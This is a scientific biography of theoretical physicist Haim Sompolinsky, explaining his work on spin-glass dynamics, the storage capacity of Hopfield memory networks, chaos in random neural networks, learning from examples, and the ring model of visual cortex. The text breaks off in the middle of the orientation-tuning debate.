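# Haim Sompolinsky: a scientific biography

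## Physics training and the theory of spin glasses, 1949 to 1984

Haim Sompolinsky, born in Copenhagen in 1949, is an Israeli theoretical physicist who helped found theoretical neuroscience, the study of the brain with mathematical models. According to the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Haim Sompolinsky* (2026), he is professor emeritus at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a professor at Harvard. His career matters mainly because he took mathematics that physicists had developed for disordered magnets and used it to explain how networks of neurons store memories and process information.

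### From Bar-Ilan to Harvard

The family moved to Israel in 1951. Sompolinsky studied at the Ponevezh Yeshiva, a Talmudic academy, and served in the intelligence branch of the Israeli army, according to the Emet Prize's *Prof. Haim Sompolinsky*. His father, David, was a microbiologist and an observant Orthodox Jew. In *Physicist Haim Sompolinsky first Israeli to win largest brain science research prize*, Sompolinsky told Ghert-Zand that his father's library held the Talmud alongside books on mathematics and physics.

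He took all his degrees at Bar-Ilan University, near Tel Aviv: a bachelor's in physics and mathematics in 1972, a master's in 1973 and a doctorate in 1980. In the Hebrew University's *Curriculum Vitae* of 2012, he names M. Luban and S. Havlin as the professors he worked with from 1972 to 1980, so they were presumably his supervisors. All nine papers he lists up to 1980 were written with Havlin and concern potassium dihydrogen phosphate and related crystals, which suggests that his thesis did too. Each hydrogen atom in these crystals sits at one of two places along a bond, and the atoms settle into an ordered pattern as the crystal cools. Sompolinsky and Havlin studied how the crystals respond to electric fields and how their hydrogen atoms move at low frequencies. He had therefore studied the collective motion of two-state units for years before he published anything on magnets.

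Sompolinsky probably began his postdoctoral work at Harvard in 1980. His CV gives the dates as 1980 to 1982, the Simons Foundation's *Haim Sompolinsky, Ph.D* places the post after his 1980 doctorate, and he held a Rothschild Fellowship for postdoctoral research dated 1980. The Emet Prize gives the starting year as 1979, possibly because he won another postdoctoral fellowship that year. In 1982 he returned to Bar-Ilan as associate professor.

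His supervisor at Harvard was Bertrand Halperin, an authority on how matter behaves in time near a phase transition. In *A Career in Physics*, Halperin (2020) recalls writing some sixteen papers with Pierre Hohenberg, most on this subject. According to that work, two magnets with the same energy function have the same equilibrium properties but can relax towards equilibrium in quite different ways. This bears directly on what Sompolinsky did next. Halperin had been a doctoral student of John Hopfield, whose 1982 model of memory Sompolinsky later solved.

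### Order, mean fields and frustration

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a large system from the interactions of its parts. In a magnet, each atom carries a small magnetic moment, or spin, which in the simplest models points either up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). Because 10²³ spins are too many to track individually, the theory gives each arrangement a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the energy of the arrangement and T is the temperature in suitable units. In hot iron the up and down spins cancel, but below about 770 °C more of them point one way than the other. This change in the collective state is called a phase transition. The average spin m is its order parameter, a number that summarises the state of the whole system and changes character at the transition, in this case from zero to a nonzero value.

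An exact calculation of m is usually out of reach, because each spin depends on its neighbours and they depend on theirs. Mean-field theory replaces the many influences on one unit by their statistics and then solves for those statistics self-consistently. In the simplest magnet, a spin feels a field Jm from all the others together, J being the total strength of the coupling. A spin in a field h has the average value tanh(h/T). But the average of one spin must equal the average of all of them, and therefore

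m = tanh(Jm/T).

Above T = J, the only solution is m = 0. Below it, there are two more, one with most spins up and one with most spins down.

In iron, neighbouring spins have a lower energy when they point the same way. A spin glass is a magnet whose atoms interact with random signs and strengths, so no arrangement of the spins satisfies every interaction. In the standard example, copper containing a little manganese, the manganese atoms lie at random places, and the coupling between any two of them changes sign with distance.

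Three spins are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the couplings between spins 1 and 2 and between spins 2 and 3 favour alignment, while the coupling between spins 1 and 3 favours opposite directions. If spins 1 and 2 are both up, spin 3 violates its coupling with spin 1 when it is up and its coupling with spin 2 when it is down. None of the eight arrangements satisfies all three couplings, and six of them tie for the lowest energy. If all three couplings favoured alignment, only two arrangements would have the lowest energy, all up and all down. Physicists call this conflict between couplings frustration, and in a large sample it produces an enormous number of very different arrangements with nearly the same energy. Neurons joined by synapses form a system of the same kind, since each neuron is either firing or silent and the synapses push neurons towards one state or the other with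 widely varying strengths.

The average spin cannot serve as an order parameter for a spin glass, because about half the frozen spins point up and half down. In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson proposed an order parameter, q, that compares each spin with its own value at a later time. It is the product sᵢ(0)sᵢ(t), averaged over all spins after a long time t. It is zero if the spins keep flipping and positive if each has frozen in its own direction.

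### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

Edwards and Anderson placed their spins on a lattice, where only neighbours interact, and had to approximate. David Sherrington, a physicist in London, wanted an exactly solvable case against which to test the approximations. Charbonneau (2022), in *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique*, reconstructs what followed. Sherrington knew that mean-field theory should be exact if every spin interacts with every other, and in 1975 he and Scott Kirkpatrick of IBM published a model with the energy

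E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of the N spins. Each coupling Jᵢⱼ is a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1/N, drawn once and then fixed. The variance has to shrink in this way because spin i feels the field Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ. Adding up N terms of random sign and typical size 1/√N gives a total of order one, however large the system. The spin-glass transition then lies at T = 1.

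The model was much harder to solve than it looked. Its properties depend on the logarithm of the partition function Z, averaged over the random couplings, where Z is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all arrangements. Sherrington used the replica trick, which replaces this average with the average of Zⁿ and then lets n go to zero in the resulting formula. Zⁿ describes n copies of the system with identical couplings, and he treated all pairs of copies as equivalent. His solution gave a negative entropy at zero temperature, which is impossible because entropy here is the logarithm of a number of arrangements, and that number is at least one. David Thouless refereed the paper, and Sherrington remembers the objection as "It can't be exactly solvable, because it's wrong!" By 1978 Thouless and his student Jairo de Almeida had shown that the error came from treating the copies as equivalent.

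Giorgio Parisi, then at Frascati near Rome, corrected the original solution in *Infinite Number of Order Parameters for Spin-Glasses* (1979). He divided the copies into groups, the groups into subgroups and so on without end, which turned the single number q into a function q(x), with x running from 0 to 1. As Charbonneau recounts, this gave a lowest energy of −0.7633 per spin. Kirkpatrick's simulations pointed to about −0.76, whereas the original solution had given −0.798. The entropy at zero temperature was now consistent with zero. Michel Talagrand found a proof three decades after the model appeared, according to *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022).

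The variable x had entered the theory as a label for groups of copies, in the limit where the number of copies goes to zero, and its physical meaning was unclear. Thouless, de Almeida and Michael Kosterlitz checked that Parisi's solution was stable near the transition, but they still asked what the formal manipulations meant physically. That question was open when Sompolinsky took up spin glasses at Harvard.

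### One spin in place of many

Sompolinsky approached the problem through dynamics, asking how the spins move rather than which arrangements of them are probable. He worked with Annette Zippelius, a German theoretical physicist who was at the Technical University of Munich by the beginning of 1982. They published the main results in *Dynamic Theory of the Spin-Glass Phase* (1981) and a full account in *Relaxational dynamics of the Edwards-Anderson model* (1982). ICTP (2026), the physics centre in Trieste that awards the Dirac Medal, puts this work first among his contributions.

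They began by softening the spins. Each sᵢ may take any value, but an energy V(s) with its lowest points near +1 and −1 keeps it close to one of the two. The spin then slides down the slope of its energy while thermal noise ξ shakes it:

dsᵢ/dt = −V′(sᵢ) + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + ξᵢ(t).

This is a set of N equations linked by the random couplings. Sompolinsky and Zippelius next averaged over those couplings, using a method of Cirano De Dominicis in which one writes down the probability of an entire history of the system. The probabilities of all histories add up to one whatever the couplings are, so one can average them directly. This is an advantage over the replica method, which has to average a logarithm and uses copies of the system to do it. The averaging leaves two functions. The correlation C(t, t′) is the average of s(t)s(t′). The response G(t, t′) is the change in the average spin at time t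 after a brief, weak field at the earlier time t′.

When N goes to infinity all spins become statistically alike, and the N equations reduce to one:

ds/dt = −V′(s) + ∫ G(t, t′) s(t′) dt′ + φ(t) + ξ(t).

The random force φ represents the summed input from all the other spins. It is Gaussian, and its correlation in time is C(t, t′). The integral over all earlier times t′ is the effect of the spin's own past. At time t′ the spin slightly tilts the others, and because the coupling is the same in both directions, their tilt later acts back on it. To close the theory, one requires C and G to equal the correlation and response of the spin that the equation describes. The reasoning is the same as for m = tanh(Jm/T), but with functions of time in place of the single number m.

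Above the transition temperature T_c, correlations die away, and the response follows from them by the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, the equilibrium law that relates a system's response to a small disturbance to its spontaneous fluctuations. Below T_c, part of the correlation persists, and Sompolinsky and Zippelius showed that one cannot in general treat this part as a constant. In the solution at the edge of stability, correlations decay as a power of time, t^(−ν). Near T_c the exponent is ν ≈ 1/2 − (1/π)(1 − T/T_c), whereas earlier theories had predicted 1/2. In a further paper, *Relaxational dynamics of the infinite-ranged spin glass with n-component spins* (1982), Sompolinsky and Zippelius found that a stable solution below T_c has to violate the fluctuation–dissipation theorem.

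Szamel (2026), in *Glauber dynamics of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin-glass model*, points out that soft spins require an expansion in the strength of V, which makes the results hard to compare with simulations of true two-valued spins. Szamel derives the corresponding theory for two-valued spins at and above T_c, which has the familiar structure of a single spin subject to a Gaussian field with correlation C and a reaction to its own past flips. At T_c the correlation falls as A/√t with A = 0.964 ± 0.007, in agreement with simulations of up to 16,384 spins. No earlier theory had produced this number. Szamel also notes that the reaction term vanishes if the coupling from i to j is independent of the coupling from j to i, a simplification that matters for neurons, whose synapses work in one direction.

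### A hierarchy of time scales

Sompolinsky gave his own answer to the question about x in a sole-author 1981 letter, *Time-dependent order parameters in spin-glasses*. He proposed that a spin glass below T_c has a range of relaxation times tₓ, from the longest, t₀, to the shortest, t₁. As the number of spins increases, all of these times grow without limit, and so does the ratio of any longer time to any shorter one.

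It helps to imagine the energy as a landscape of valleys within valleys. By the time t₁ the system has explored the small valley in which it started. Much later it crosses into neighbouring valleys, and after an incomparably longer time it leaves the whole group. With each crossing the arrangement of spins keeps less resemblance to the original one. Two functions record the process:

q(x) = average of sᵢ(0) sᵢ(tₓ), and χ(x) = the total response up to time tₓ.

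As x goes from 1 to 0, q falls from a finite value to zero, while χ rises to a value that does not depend on temperature. In equilibrium the results agree with Parisi's. In this interpretation, x labels a time scale, and Parisi's nested groups of copies correspond to nested valleys that the system leaves one after another. The agreement was some evidence for the results, because the two derivations have little in common. In 1983 Sompolinsky and Chandan Dasgupta published a paper on the equivalence of the two descriptions.

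He kept working on spin glasses with Zippelius after his return to Bar-Ilan. The two studied magnets in which only nearby spins interact. With Gabriel Kotliar, they then studied spins that can point in any direction in space (Sompolinsky, Kotliar and Zippelius (1984), in *Exchange Stiffness and Macroscopic Anisotropy in Heisenberg Spin-Glasses*). They used time-dependent rotations as order parameters and calculated that, in the mean-field limit, the magnet's stiffness against twisting vanishes as the cube of the distance from the transition temperature.

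### Ageing

The interpretation of x as a time scale did not remain standard. In 1983 physicists found an interpretation that does not involve time, in which q(x) encodes the probability that two equilibrium states of the same sample resemble each other to a given degree. The dynamics also posed a difficulty. Sompolinsky's times grow with the number of spins, so his theory describes a system that can eventually cross every barrier and reach equilibrium. A laboratory sample has something like 10²³ spins, too many for it to reach equilibrium during any experiment.

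In 1993, Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan took the limits in the other order, making the system infinite before looking at long times after a sudden cooling. They started with a simpler solvable model and extended the analysis to the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model in 1994. In their solution, the spin glass never reaches equilibrium but ages. The correlation between two moments depends on the time since the cooling as well as on the interval between them, and an older sample changes more slowly. The long time scales come from the sample's age and do not depend on its size. The failure of the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which Sompolinsky and Zippelius had encountered as a condition of stability, became a quantity that could be calculated and, in principle, measured.

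This corrected the assumption of equilibrium. The starting point was still mean-field equations for correlation and response, but both functions now depend on two separate times and neither determines the other. Part of the hierarchy also survived. In *On the out of equilibrium order parameter in long-range spin-glasses* (1994), Baldassarri, Cugliandolo and colleagues calculated how the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model relaxes at long times. Their results suggest that the landscapes it visits at different ages are in a sense self-similar.

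In 2006 Crisanti and Leuzzi, in *On Equilibrium Dynamics of Spin-Glass Systems*, tested Sompolinsky's equilibrium theory on a solvable spin glass other than the one for which he devised it, and found that the theory's long-time limit was not thermodynamically stable. They proposed a replacement without Sompolinsky's additional order parameter. When the hierarchy has infinitely many levels, as in Parisi's solution of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, both versions lead to Parisi's equation.

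## Memory networks and the move to the Hebrew University, 1985 to 1992

By the mid-1980s, physicists who had worked on spin glasses were taking the theory into other subjects. Some of Sompolinsky's colleagues went into economics, others into biochemistry or biophysics. He chose the brain. He told Ghert-Zand that the choice was personal, because the problems attracted him and he thought he had the abilities to contribute to them. He wanted to find principles of brain function, and doubted he would be much good at applied research.

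He also had a specific problem to start with. In 1982 John Hopfield had published a model of memory whose energy has the same form as that of a spin glass. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) credits Hopfield with reviving the study of neural networks, which artificial intelligence researchers had largely abandoned. Daniel Amit and Hanoch Gutfreund, physicists at the Hebrew University's Racah Institute of Physics, took up the model with Sompolinsky. According to Kleinfeld's *Nobel honors for John Hopfield, who ushered attractor dynamics into neuroscience* (2024), the three saw a chance to solve a system with frozen randomness in its couplings and fast random noise in its units. Spin-glass theorists had spent ten years learning to handle that combination.

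The three collaborators submitted their best-known paper in July 1985, while Sompolinsky was still at Bar-Ilan. He joined the Hebrew University in Jerusalem as a professor in 1986, according to ICTP.

### The Hopfield model

A neuron in Hopfield's model is either firing (S = +1) or silent (S = −1). Neuron i receives the input hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Sⱼ, where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the synapse from neuron j to neuron i. At each step, one randomly chosen neuron is set to fire if its input is positive and to be silent if its input is negative.

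A memory is a pattern ξ that assigns +1 or −1 to each of the N neurons. To store p patterns, one sets the synapses to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ,

where the sum runs over the stored patterns. Each pattern adds to the coupling between two neurons that it puts in the same state and subtracts from the coupling between two that it puts in opposite states. This is a version of a proposal that the psychologist Donald Hebb made in 1949, that neurons active together strengthen their connections. The change at a synapse depends only on the two neurons it joins, and one presentation of a pattern is enough.

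A single stored pattern satisfies every coupling, so there is no frustration and the network is equivalent to an ordinary magnet. If fewer than half the neurons start in the wrong state, the correct majority determines the sign of every sum hᵢ, and each neuron moves to its correct state when it is updated.

The couplings are symmetric, Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, so the network has an energy, E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ. Whenever a neuron changes state to agree with its input, E falls by 2|hᵢ|. E cannot fall forever, so the network must end in a state where every neuron agrees with its input. Such a state is an attractor, a pattern of activity that the network moves towards and then stays in. (An attractor can also be a continuous family of patterns, which became important in Sompolinsky's later work.) The network recalls a memory by starting from a fragment of it and descending in energy to the nearby attractor.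 Kleinfeld illustrates this with a simulation in which 40,000 neurons hold 1,000 pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, and the network restores a whole picture from an incomplete one.

Storing many patterns causes interference. Suppose the network is exactly in one of its stored patterns. The input to neuron i is then ξᵢ, which keeps the neuron in its current state, plus a sum of contributions from all the other patterns. These contributions have random signs, and their sum is a random number with variance p/N. The neuron flips to the wrong state if this number has the opposite sign to ξᵢ and a magnitude greater than 1.

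Researchers disagreed about how many patterns the network could hold. Hopfield's simulations suggested a limit between 0.1N and 0.2N, where N is the number of neurons. But Gérard Weisbuch and Edward Posner had proved that the patterns are stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them. That limit is about 72 patterns for 1,000 neurons, and the limit per neuron falls towards zero as the network grows.

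### The solution of 1985

In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (1985), Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky showed that both results were right. Above Weisbuch and Posner's limit, the stored patterns themselves are no longer stable, but there are still stable states very close to them. A network that tolerates a few errors can therefore hold a number of patterns proportional to its size.

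Their main order parameter is the overlap

m = (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢ Sᵢ,

which is 1 when the network reproduces the pattern perfectly and close to 0 when its state is unrelated to the pattern. The fraction of neurons in the wrong state is (1 − m)/2. A further order parameter, r, measures the interference. It equals 1 if the other patterns resemble the current state only by chance. Writing α = p/N for the load, one finds that a neuron's input, measured in the direction of the pattern being recalled, is m + √(αr) z, where z is a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one.

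When the neurons themselves are free of noise, each is correct if this input is positive. Averaging over z gives

m = erf(m/√(2αr)),

where erf, the error function, rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. The interference obeys

r = 1/(1 − C)², with C = √(2/(παr)) exp(−m²/(2αr)).

C is the average change in a neuron's state per unit of small extra input. It matters because the network feeds back on itself. A slight accidental resemblance to another pattern adds a small input in that pattern's favour. This shifts the neurons towards the pattern by a fraction C of the original resemblance, which adds further input, and so on. The total resemblance is the original multiplied by 1 + C + C² + …, or 1/(1 − C), and the variance grows as the square of this factor. As in the simplest magnet, one solves for m self-consistently, but here one must find the interference at the same time.

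A solution with m above zero exists only for α below 0.138. This limit is the storage capacity, the largest number of patterns per neuron that a network can hold and still recall. At that load, m is 0.967.

A network of 1,000 neurons makes the numbers concrete, if one ignores the corrections due to its finite size:

- With 50 patterns, the expected number of wrong neurons in a recalled memory is about 0.004, so recall is almost always perfect.
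- With 100 patterns, about one neuron is wrong.
- With 138 patterns, about 16 are wrong. Interference from the other patterns would push only three or four neurons into the wrong state if there were no feedback.
- With 150 patterns, the theory has no solution near any memory, and the final state is no better than a guess at each neuron.

The calculation used the replica method and treated all copies of the system as equivalent. This assumption gave a negative entropy at zero temperature, as it had for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, but the entropy of the memory states at capacity was only −0.0014 per neuron, compared with −0.16 in that model. Amit and colleagues concluded that correcting the assumption would barely change the error rate and might raise the capacity slightly.

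Real neurons are noisy, and the theory represents this with a temperature T, so that a neuron sometimes takes the state opposite to the one its input favors. The network has three phases, depending on the load α and the noise. When both are low, it retrieves memories. When T exceeds 1 + √α, which is about 1.3 for 100 patterns in 1,000 neurons, its activity never settles. Between these is a spin-glass phase, where the network settles into a state that has no appreciable overlap with any memory. In *Deciphering the mysteries of the neural code*, an essay he wrote on receiving the Brain Prize in 2024, Sompolinsky compares this to confabulation.

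A memory can be useful without being the state with the lowest energy. Without noise, the memories have the lowest energy only up to a load of about 0.051, or 51 patterns in 1,000 neurons. Between 51 and 138 patterns, the spin-glass states have lower energy, but the memories are still surrounded by energy barriers that grow with the size of the network, so a network that starts near a memory stays there. When the network holds only a few patterns, noise can even help by removing attractors that mix several memories. These mixtures disappear at a noise level of T = 0.46, whereas the memories last until T = 1.

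A full account followed in 1987. In *50 years of spin glass theory*, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (2025) describe the work as an extension of the analysis of their model, with the patterns not being recalled acting as frozen noise.

Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, and several accounts of the prize discuss this calculation. Marc Mézard, a leading spin-glass theorist, writes in Europhysics News' *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024) that the exact computation of the capacity "gave a solid base to this whole approach". That seems to divide the credit fairly, since Hopfield had the idea and had already estimated the capacity by simulation. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky explained why the limit exists, what happens above and below it, and how it could be compatible with a theorem that appeared to rule it out.

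### Forgetting, sparse firing and one-way synapses

The theory also exposed a serious defect. As the load passes 0.138, the fraction of wrong neurons jumps from below 2 per cent to 50 per cent for every memory, old or new. People do not lose all their memories in this way when they learn one thing too many. The loss of neurons can have the same effect. If 1,000 neurons hold 100 patterns and half the neurons die, the load doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 and the survivors cannot recall even their own part of any pattern. Noise also becomes more disruptive, because each survivor receives fewer inputs. Sompolinsky notes that stronger synapses can compensate for this second effect, though not for the higher load. Later models avoid the sudden collapse by rehearsing memories, for instance during sleep, and consolidating them gradually.

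Biologists had other objections, most of which Sompolinsky set out himself in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* (1988). In a random pattern of +1s and −1s, half the neurons fire, but far fewer than half of cortical neurons are active at any time. A neuron in Hopfield's model also excites some of its neighbours and inhibits others, while a cortical neuron generally does only one or the other.

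He answered both points with a different rule for the synapses, which David Willshaw had proposed some twenty years earlier. Only a small fraction f of the neurons fires in each memory. A synapse between two excitatory neurons has one of two strengths, depending on whether they have ever fired together in a stored pattern, and uniform inhibition silences all neurons except those with the strongest input. A separate population of inhibitory neurons can supply this inhibition, much as in the cortex. Sparse firing also lets the network store more patterns. In the best circuits of N neurons, the number of patterns can approach N/(f ln(1/f)), or about 22 per neuron for f = 1 per cent, although each carries only about a twelfth of the information in a pattern where half the neurons fire.

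The symmetry of the synapses was a harder problem because the whole theory depends on it. In the brain, one neuron often has a synapse onto another with none in return. Without symmetry there is no energy function, and nothing guarantees that the network will settle. In 1988 Sompolinsky argued that the consequences depend on the kind of asymmetry. If it is random and weak enough, the network's activity fluctuates chaotically but stays near the memory, which can still be read out by averaging over time. Some learning rules produce asymmetric synapses with perfectly stable memories. Kleinfeld adds some experimental support for the symmetry assumption, noting that pairs of neurons have synapses in both directions more often than chance would predict.

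Asymmetric connections also allow a network to recall memories in sequence. Suppose a network has, alongside its fast Hebbian synapses, a second set that links each pattern to the next and acts after a delay. The fast synapses hold the network in one memory for roughly the length of the delay, and then the slow ones, if strong enough, push it into the next. David Kleinfeld and Sompolinsky applied this idea in 1988 to the circuits that generate rhythmic movement in animals.

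Sompolinsky wrote in the same article that the field's impact on neuroscience had been "marginal so far". He saw evidence for attractors in neurons that keep firing while an animal holds something in short-term memory. But these neurons fire at low rates and with large fluctuations, which is hard to reconcile with a network at rest in a stable state.

### Chaos in random networks

One possible source of those fluctuations is the network itself. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, removed the stored patterns, the symmetry and the external noise, and asked what a large network with entirely random synapses does. Andrea Crisanti was the physicist who would test Sompolinsky's spin-glass dynamics two decades later, and Hans-Jürgen Sommers was another spin-glass theorist. Their model is

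dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is the total input to neuron i, and tanh(xᵢ) is its activity, which varies smoothly between −1 and +1. The couplings are random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N, drawn independently for each direction between a pair of neurons. The gain g sets the overall strength of the synapses.

For small activity, tanh(x) is close to x. The term −xᵢ then makes activity decay at rate 1, while the couplings amplify some patterns of activity at rates up to g. All activity dies out if g is below 1, but if g is above 1, some patterns grow until the flattening of tanh stops them.

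To find out what happens then, Sompolinsky and his colleagues used the method he had developed with Zippelius and replaced the N equations with one:

dx/dt = −x + η(t),

where η is a random Gaussian input whose correlation in time is g² times the correlation of tanh(x). The spin-glass equation's reaction term drops out, because the couplings in the two directions are independent.

Let Δ(τ) be the average of x(t)x(t + τ). Self-consistency requires

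d²Δ/dτ² = Δ − g²C(τ),

where C is the correlation of tanh(x). Mathematically this is Newton's equation for a ball rolling over a hilly surface, with τ in the role of time and Δ as the ball's position. A ball that stays put would describe a network frozen in a fixed state, and a ball that rolls back and forth would describe a periodic one. Above g = 1 the stable solution is the one in which the ball comes to rest at Δ = 0. The network then gradually loses all trace of its earlier activity, although its equations contain nothing random once the couplings are fixed. Two copies that start almost identically drift apart exponentially, which is the definition of chaos. The rate at which they separate, the Lyapunov exponent, rises continuously from zero at g = 1.

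The result is exact in the limit of infinite N, but it depends on the shape of the neuron's response. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) shows that chaos sets in abruptly, with a Lyapunov exponent well above zero, if the response is steeper at moderate inputs than at zero input. With tanh, which is steepest at zero, the onset is gradual.

This is a very abstract model of the cortex, since its neurons have smooth levels of activity instead of discrete pulses and each can both excite and inhibit. But it showed that irregular activity does not require an outside source of noise. Kadmon and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks*, returned to the problem with the irregular firing of real neurons in mind. The model has also become standard in machine learning, where many researchers expect networks to compute best near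 the boundary between order and chaos. Sompolinsky had a large part in the two early connections between neural computation and statistical mechanics that Huang and Deng (2026) name in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*: spin-glass models of memory and the analysis of chaotic random networks.

### Learning from examples

In the memory models, a formula sets the synapses. Brains and machines often have no such formula for what they learn and have to infer a rule from examples. In the late 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner showed how to apply statistical mechanics to such learning by treating the synapses as variables and the neurons' activity as fixed. She calculated, for instance, that no choice of synapses can make more than 2N random patterns stable in a network of N neurons.

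Sompolinsky began working on learning in neural networks with Naftali Tishby and Sebastian Seung, both physicists by training. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990), they considered a network that learns to imitate another. The simplest case is the perceptron, which multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with unknown weights labels random inputs, and a "student" looks for weights that reproduce the labels. The energy is the number of errors the student makes on these examples, and the temperature represents randomness in the training. They studied the generalisation error, which is the probability that the student gives a wrong output for a new input.

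If the weights can take any value and the training error varies smoothly with them, the generalisation error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the generalisation error can drop suddenly to zero. A student with one wrong weight out of 1,000 errs on roughly 2 per cent of inputs, so a couple of thousand examples will almost certainly rule it out. Students with many wrong weights err more often, but there are so many more of them that some still fit the examples for longer. Once the examples have ruled out the last of these, only the exact rule remains. With continuous weights, there is no such gap between the exact rule and the closest wrong student, because a student can always be wrong by a little less.

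Gardner and Bernard Derrida, and separately Géza Györgyi, found the same transition by similar methods at about the same time. Soon afterwards, Baum and Lyuu (1991) proved in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that with 2.0821 examples per weight, the probability that any other set of ±1 weights fits all the examples is vanishingly small. A student with enough examples to determine the rule may still fail to find it, because over a range of sample sizes perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable spin-glass state, in which the student can remain stuck with a poor set of weights.

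The three presented the theory to computer scientists in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (1991), at the main conference on the mathematics of learning. In the longer *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), they also treated rules that no choice of the student's weights can reproduce exactly. For these rules, a convenient approximation that averages over the examples too early generally fails, and one needs the full replica method. Computer scientists at the time relied mostly on Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, whose worst-case bounds can be far above the typical error. Seung and Tishby later worked with the computer scientists Haussler and Kearns to make some of the physicists' ideas rigorous. The bounds in their *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* are often considerably tighter than the older ones and allow for sudden transitions in learning.

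## Brain circuits, research centres and students in Jerusalem, 1992 to 2010

From the early 1990s, Sompolinsky built models of particular brain circuits, detailed enough for experimenters to test. He did this work in Jerusalem and, until 2000, also as a visiting researcher at Bell Laboratories in Murray Hill, New Jersey. In Jerusalem he co-founded the Interdisciplinary Center for Neural Computation, which brought physicists, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists together and trained doctoral students. (Sources date its founding to 1990, 1991 or 1992.) The staff at Bell Laboratories included David Kleinfeld, his co-author on rhythmic movement, and Pierre Hohenberg, Halperin's long-standing collaborator, who communicated the first of the new models to the journal that published it.

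### A ring of neurons

Most of the synapses on a cortical neuron come from other cortical neurons, and far fewer come from the senses. In his Brain Prize essay, Sompolinsky recalls that this puzzle led him to hypothesize that a cortical circuit generates a family of activity patterns by itself, one for each possible value of some feature of the world, and that sensory input selects the pattern that fits best.

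He tested the idea on the primary visual cortex, where each neuron responds best to edges of one orientation. These neurons receive visual input from the thalamus, whose neurons respond about equally to all orientations. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered the cortical preference, had proposed that each cortical neuron receives input from thalamic neurons whose fields of view lie in a row, so that an edge along the row excites all of them. In *Theory of orientation tuning in visual cortex* (1995), Ben-Yishai, Lev Bar-Or and Sompolinsky asked whether the cortex could produce sharp tuning even if the input from the thalamus depended only weakly on orientation.

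Their model places neurons on a ring according to preferred angle θ. The net effect of a neuron at θ′ on a neuron at θ is

J(θ − θ′) = −J₀ + J₂ cos 2(θ − θ′).

With J₂ larger than J₀, neurons with similar preferences excite each other and those with very different preferences inhibit each other. The factor 2 appears because a line turned through 180° looks the same. A neuron is silent if its input is below a threshold, and above the threshold its activity rises with slope β.

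Suppose the stimulus has no orientation and all neurons are equally active, apart from a slight chance unevenness a cos 2θ. Averaged over the ring, the connections turn this into an extra input of (J₂a/2) cos 2θ, and the neurons turn that input into extra activity of (βJ₂a/2) cos 2θ. If J₂ is greater than 2/β, the new unevenness is larger than the old one, so it grows until the neurons far from the peak fall silent. What remains is a bump of activity that the circuit has formed by itself. The distance θc from its peak to its edge, in radians, satisfies

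βJ₂(θc − ¼ sin 4θc) = π.

The strength of the stimulus does not appear in this equation. This was attractive because experimenters had found that raising the contrast of a stimulus makes neurons fire more but hardly broadens their tuning. Ben-Yishai and colleagues used β = 0.1 and J₂ = 112, which give a θc of about 29°, close to the average for the cat's simple cells, the cortical cells nearest the thalamic input. Doubling J₂ reduces θc to about 22°.

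The bump can sit anywhere on the ring, so its possible positions form a continuous family called a ring attractor. No barrier separates one position from the next, and an input that varies with orientation by only 1 per cent is enough to move the bump to the matching position. If the stimulus then turns abruptly from 0° to 60°, the bump travels through the angles between, briefly activating neurons that prefer orientations that were never shown. Ben-Yishai and colleagues called this virtual rotation. With a somewhat stronger directional input, the bump moved at 200 to 400 degrees per second, within the range that psychologists had measured for people mentally rotating objects.

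They also predicted that two neurons on opposite sides of the bump's peak should fluctuate in opposite directions, even though they excite each other, because noise makes the bump wander slightly. Two neurons on the same side should fluctuate together.

Not all of the ring model's elements were new. Shun-ichi Amari had shown in 1977 that short-range excitation and longer-range inhibition can sustain a localised bump of activity, and David Somers and colleagues published a related simulation of visual cortex in 1995, the same year as the ring model. The ring model was simple enough to solve by hand, which made it clear how each property of the circuit shapes the response.

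### The dispute over visual cortex

An experiment soon challenged the model in the visual cortex, the area it was meant to describe. Ferster, Chung and Wheat recorded voltages inside simple cells while cats viewed moving gratings (*Orientation selectivity of thalamic input to simple cells of cat visual cortex*, 1996). They then cooled the cortex, which silenced most of its neurons but left the synapses from the thalamus working. The orientation tuning of the voltage hardly changed. This favoured Hubel and Wiesel's explanation, since the tuning was already present in the input from the thalamus.

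Sompolinsky and Robert Shapley, a vision scientist at New York University, replied in *New perspectives on the mechanisms for orientation selectivity* (1997). They pointed out that the voltage tuning in the cooled cortex was broad, with a half-width of about 45° in most cells, whereas the firing of simple cells has a half-width of about 20°. A neuron's firing threshold can narrow the tuning, because only the top of the voltage curve triggers firing. But a higher contrast would then lift more of the curve above threshold and broaden the tuning, which does not happen.

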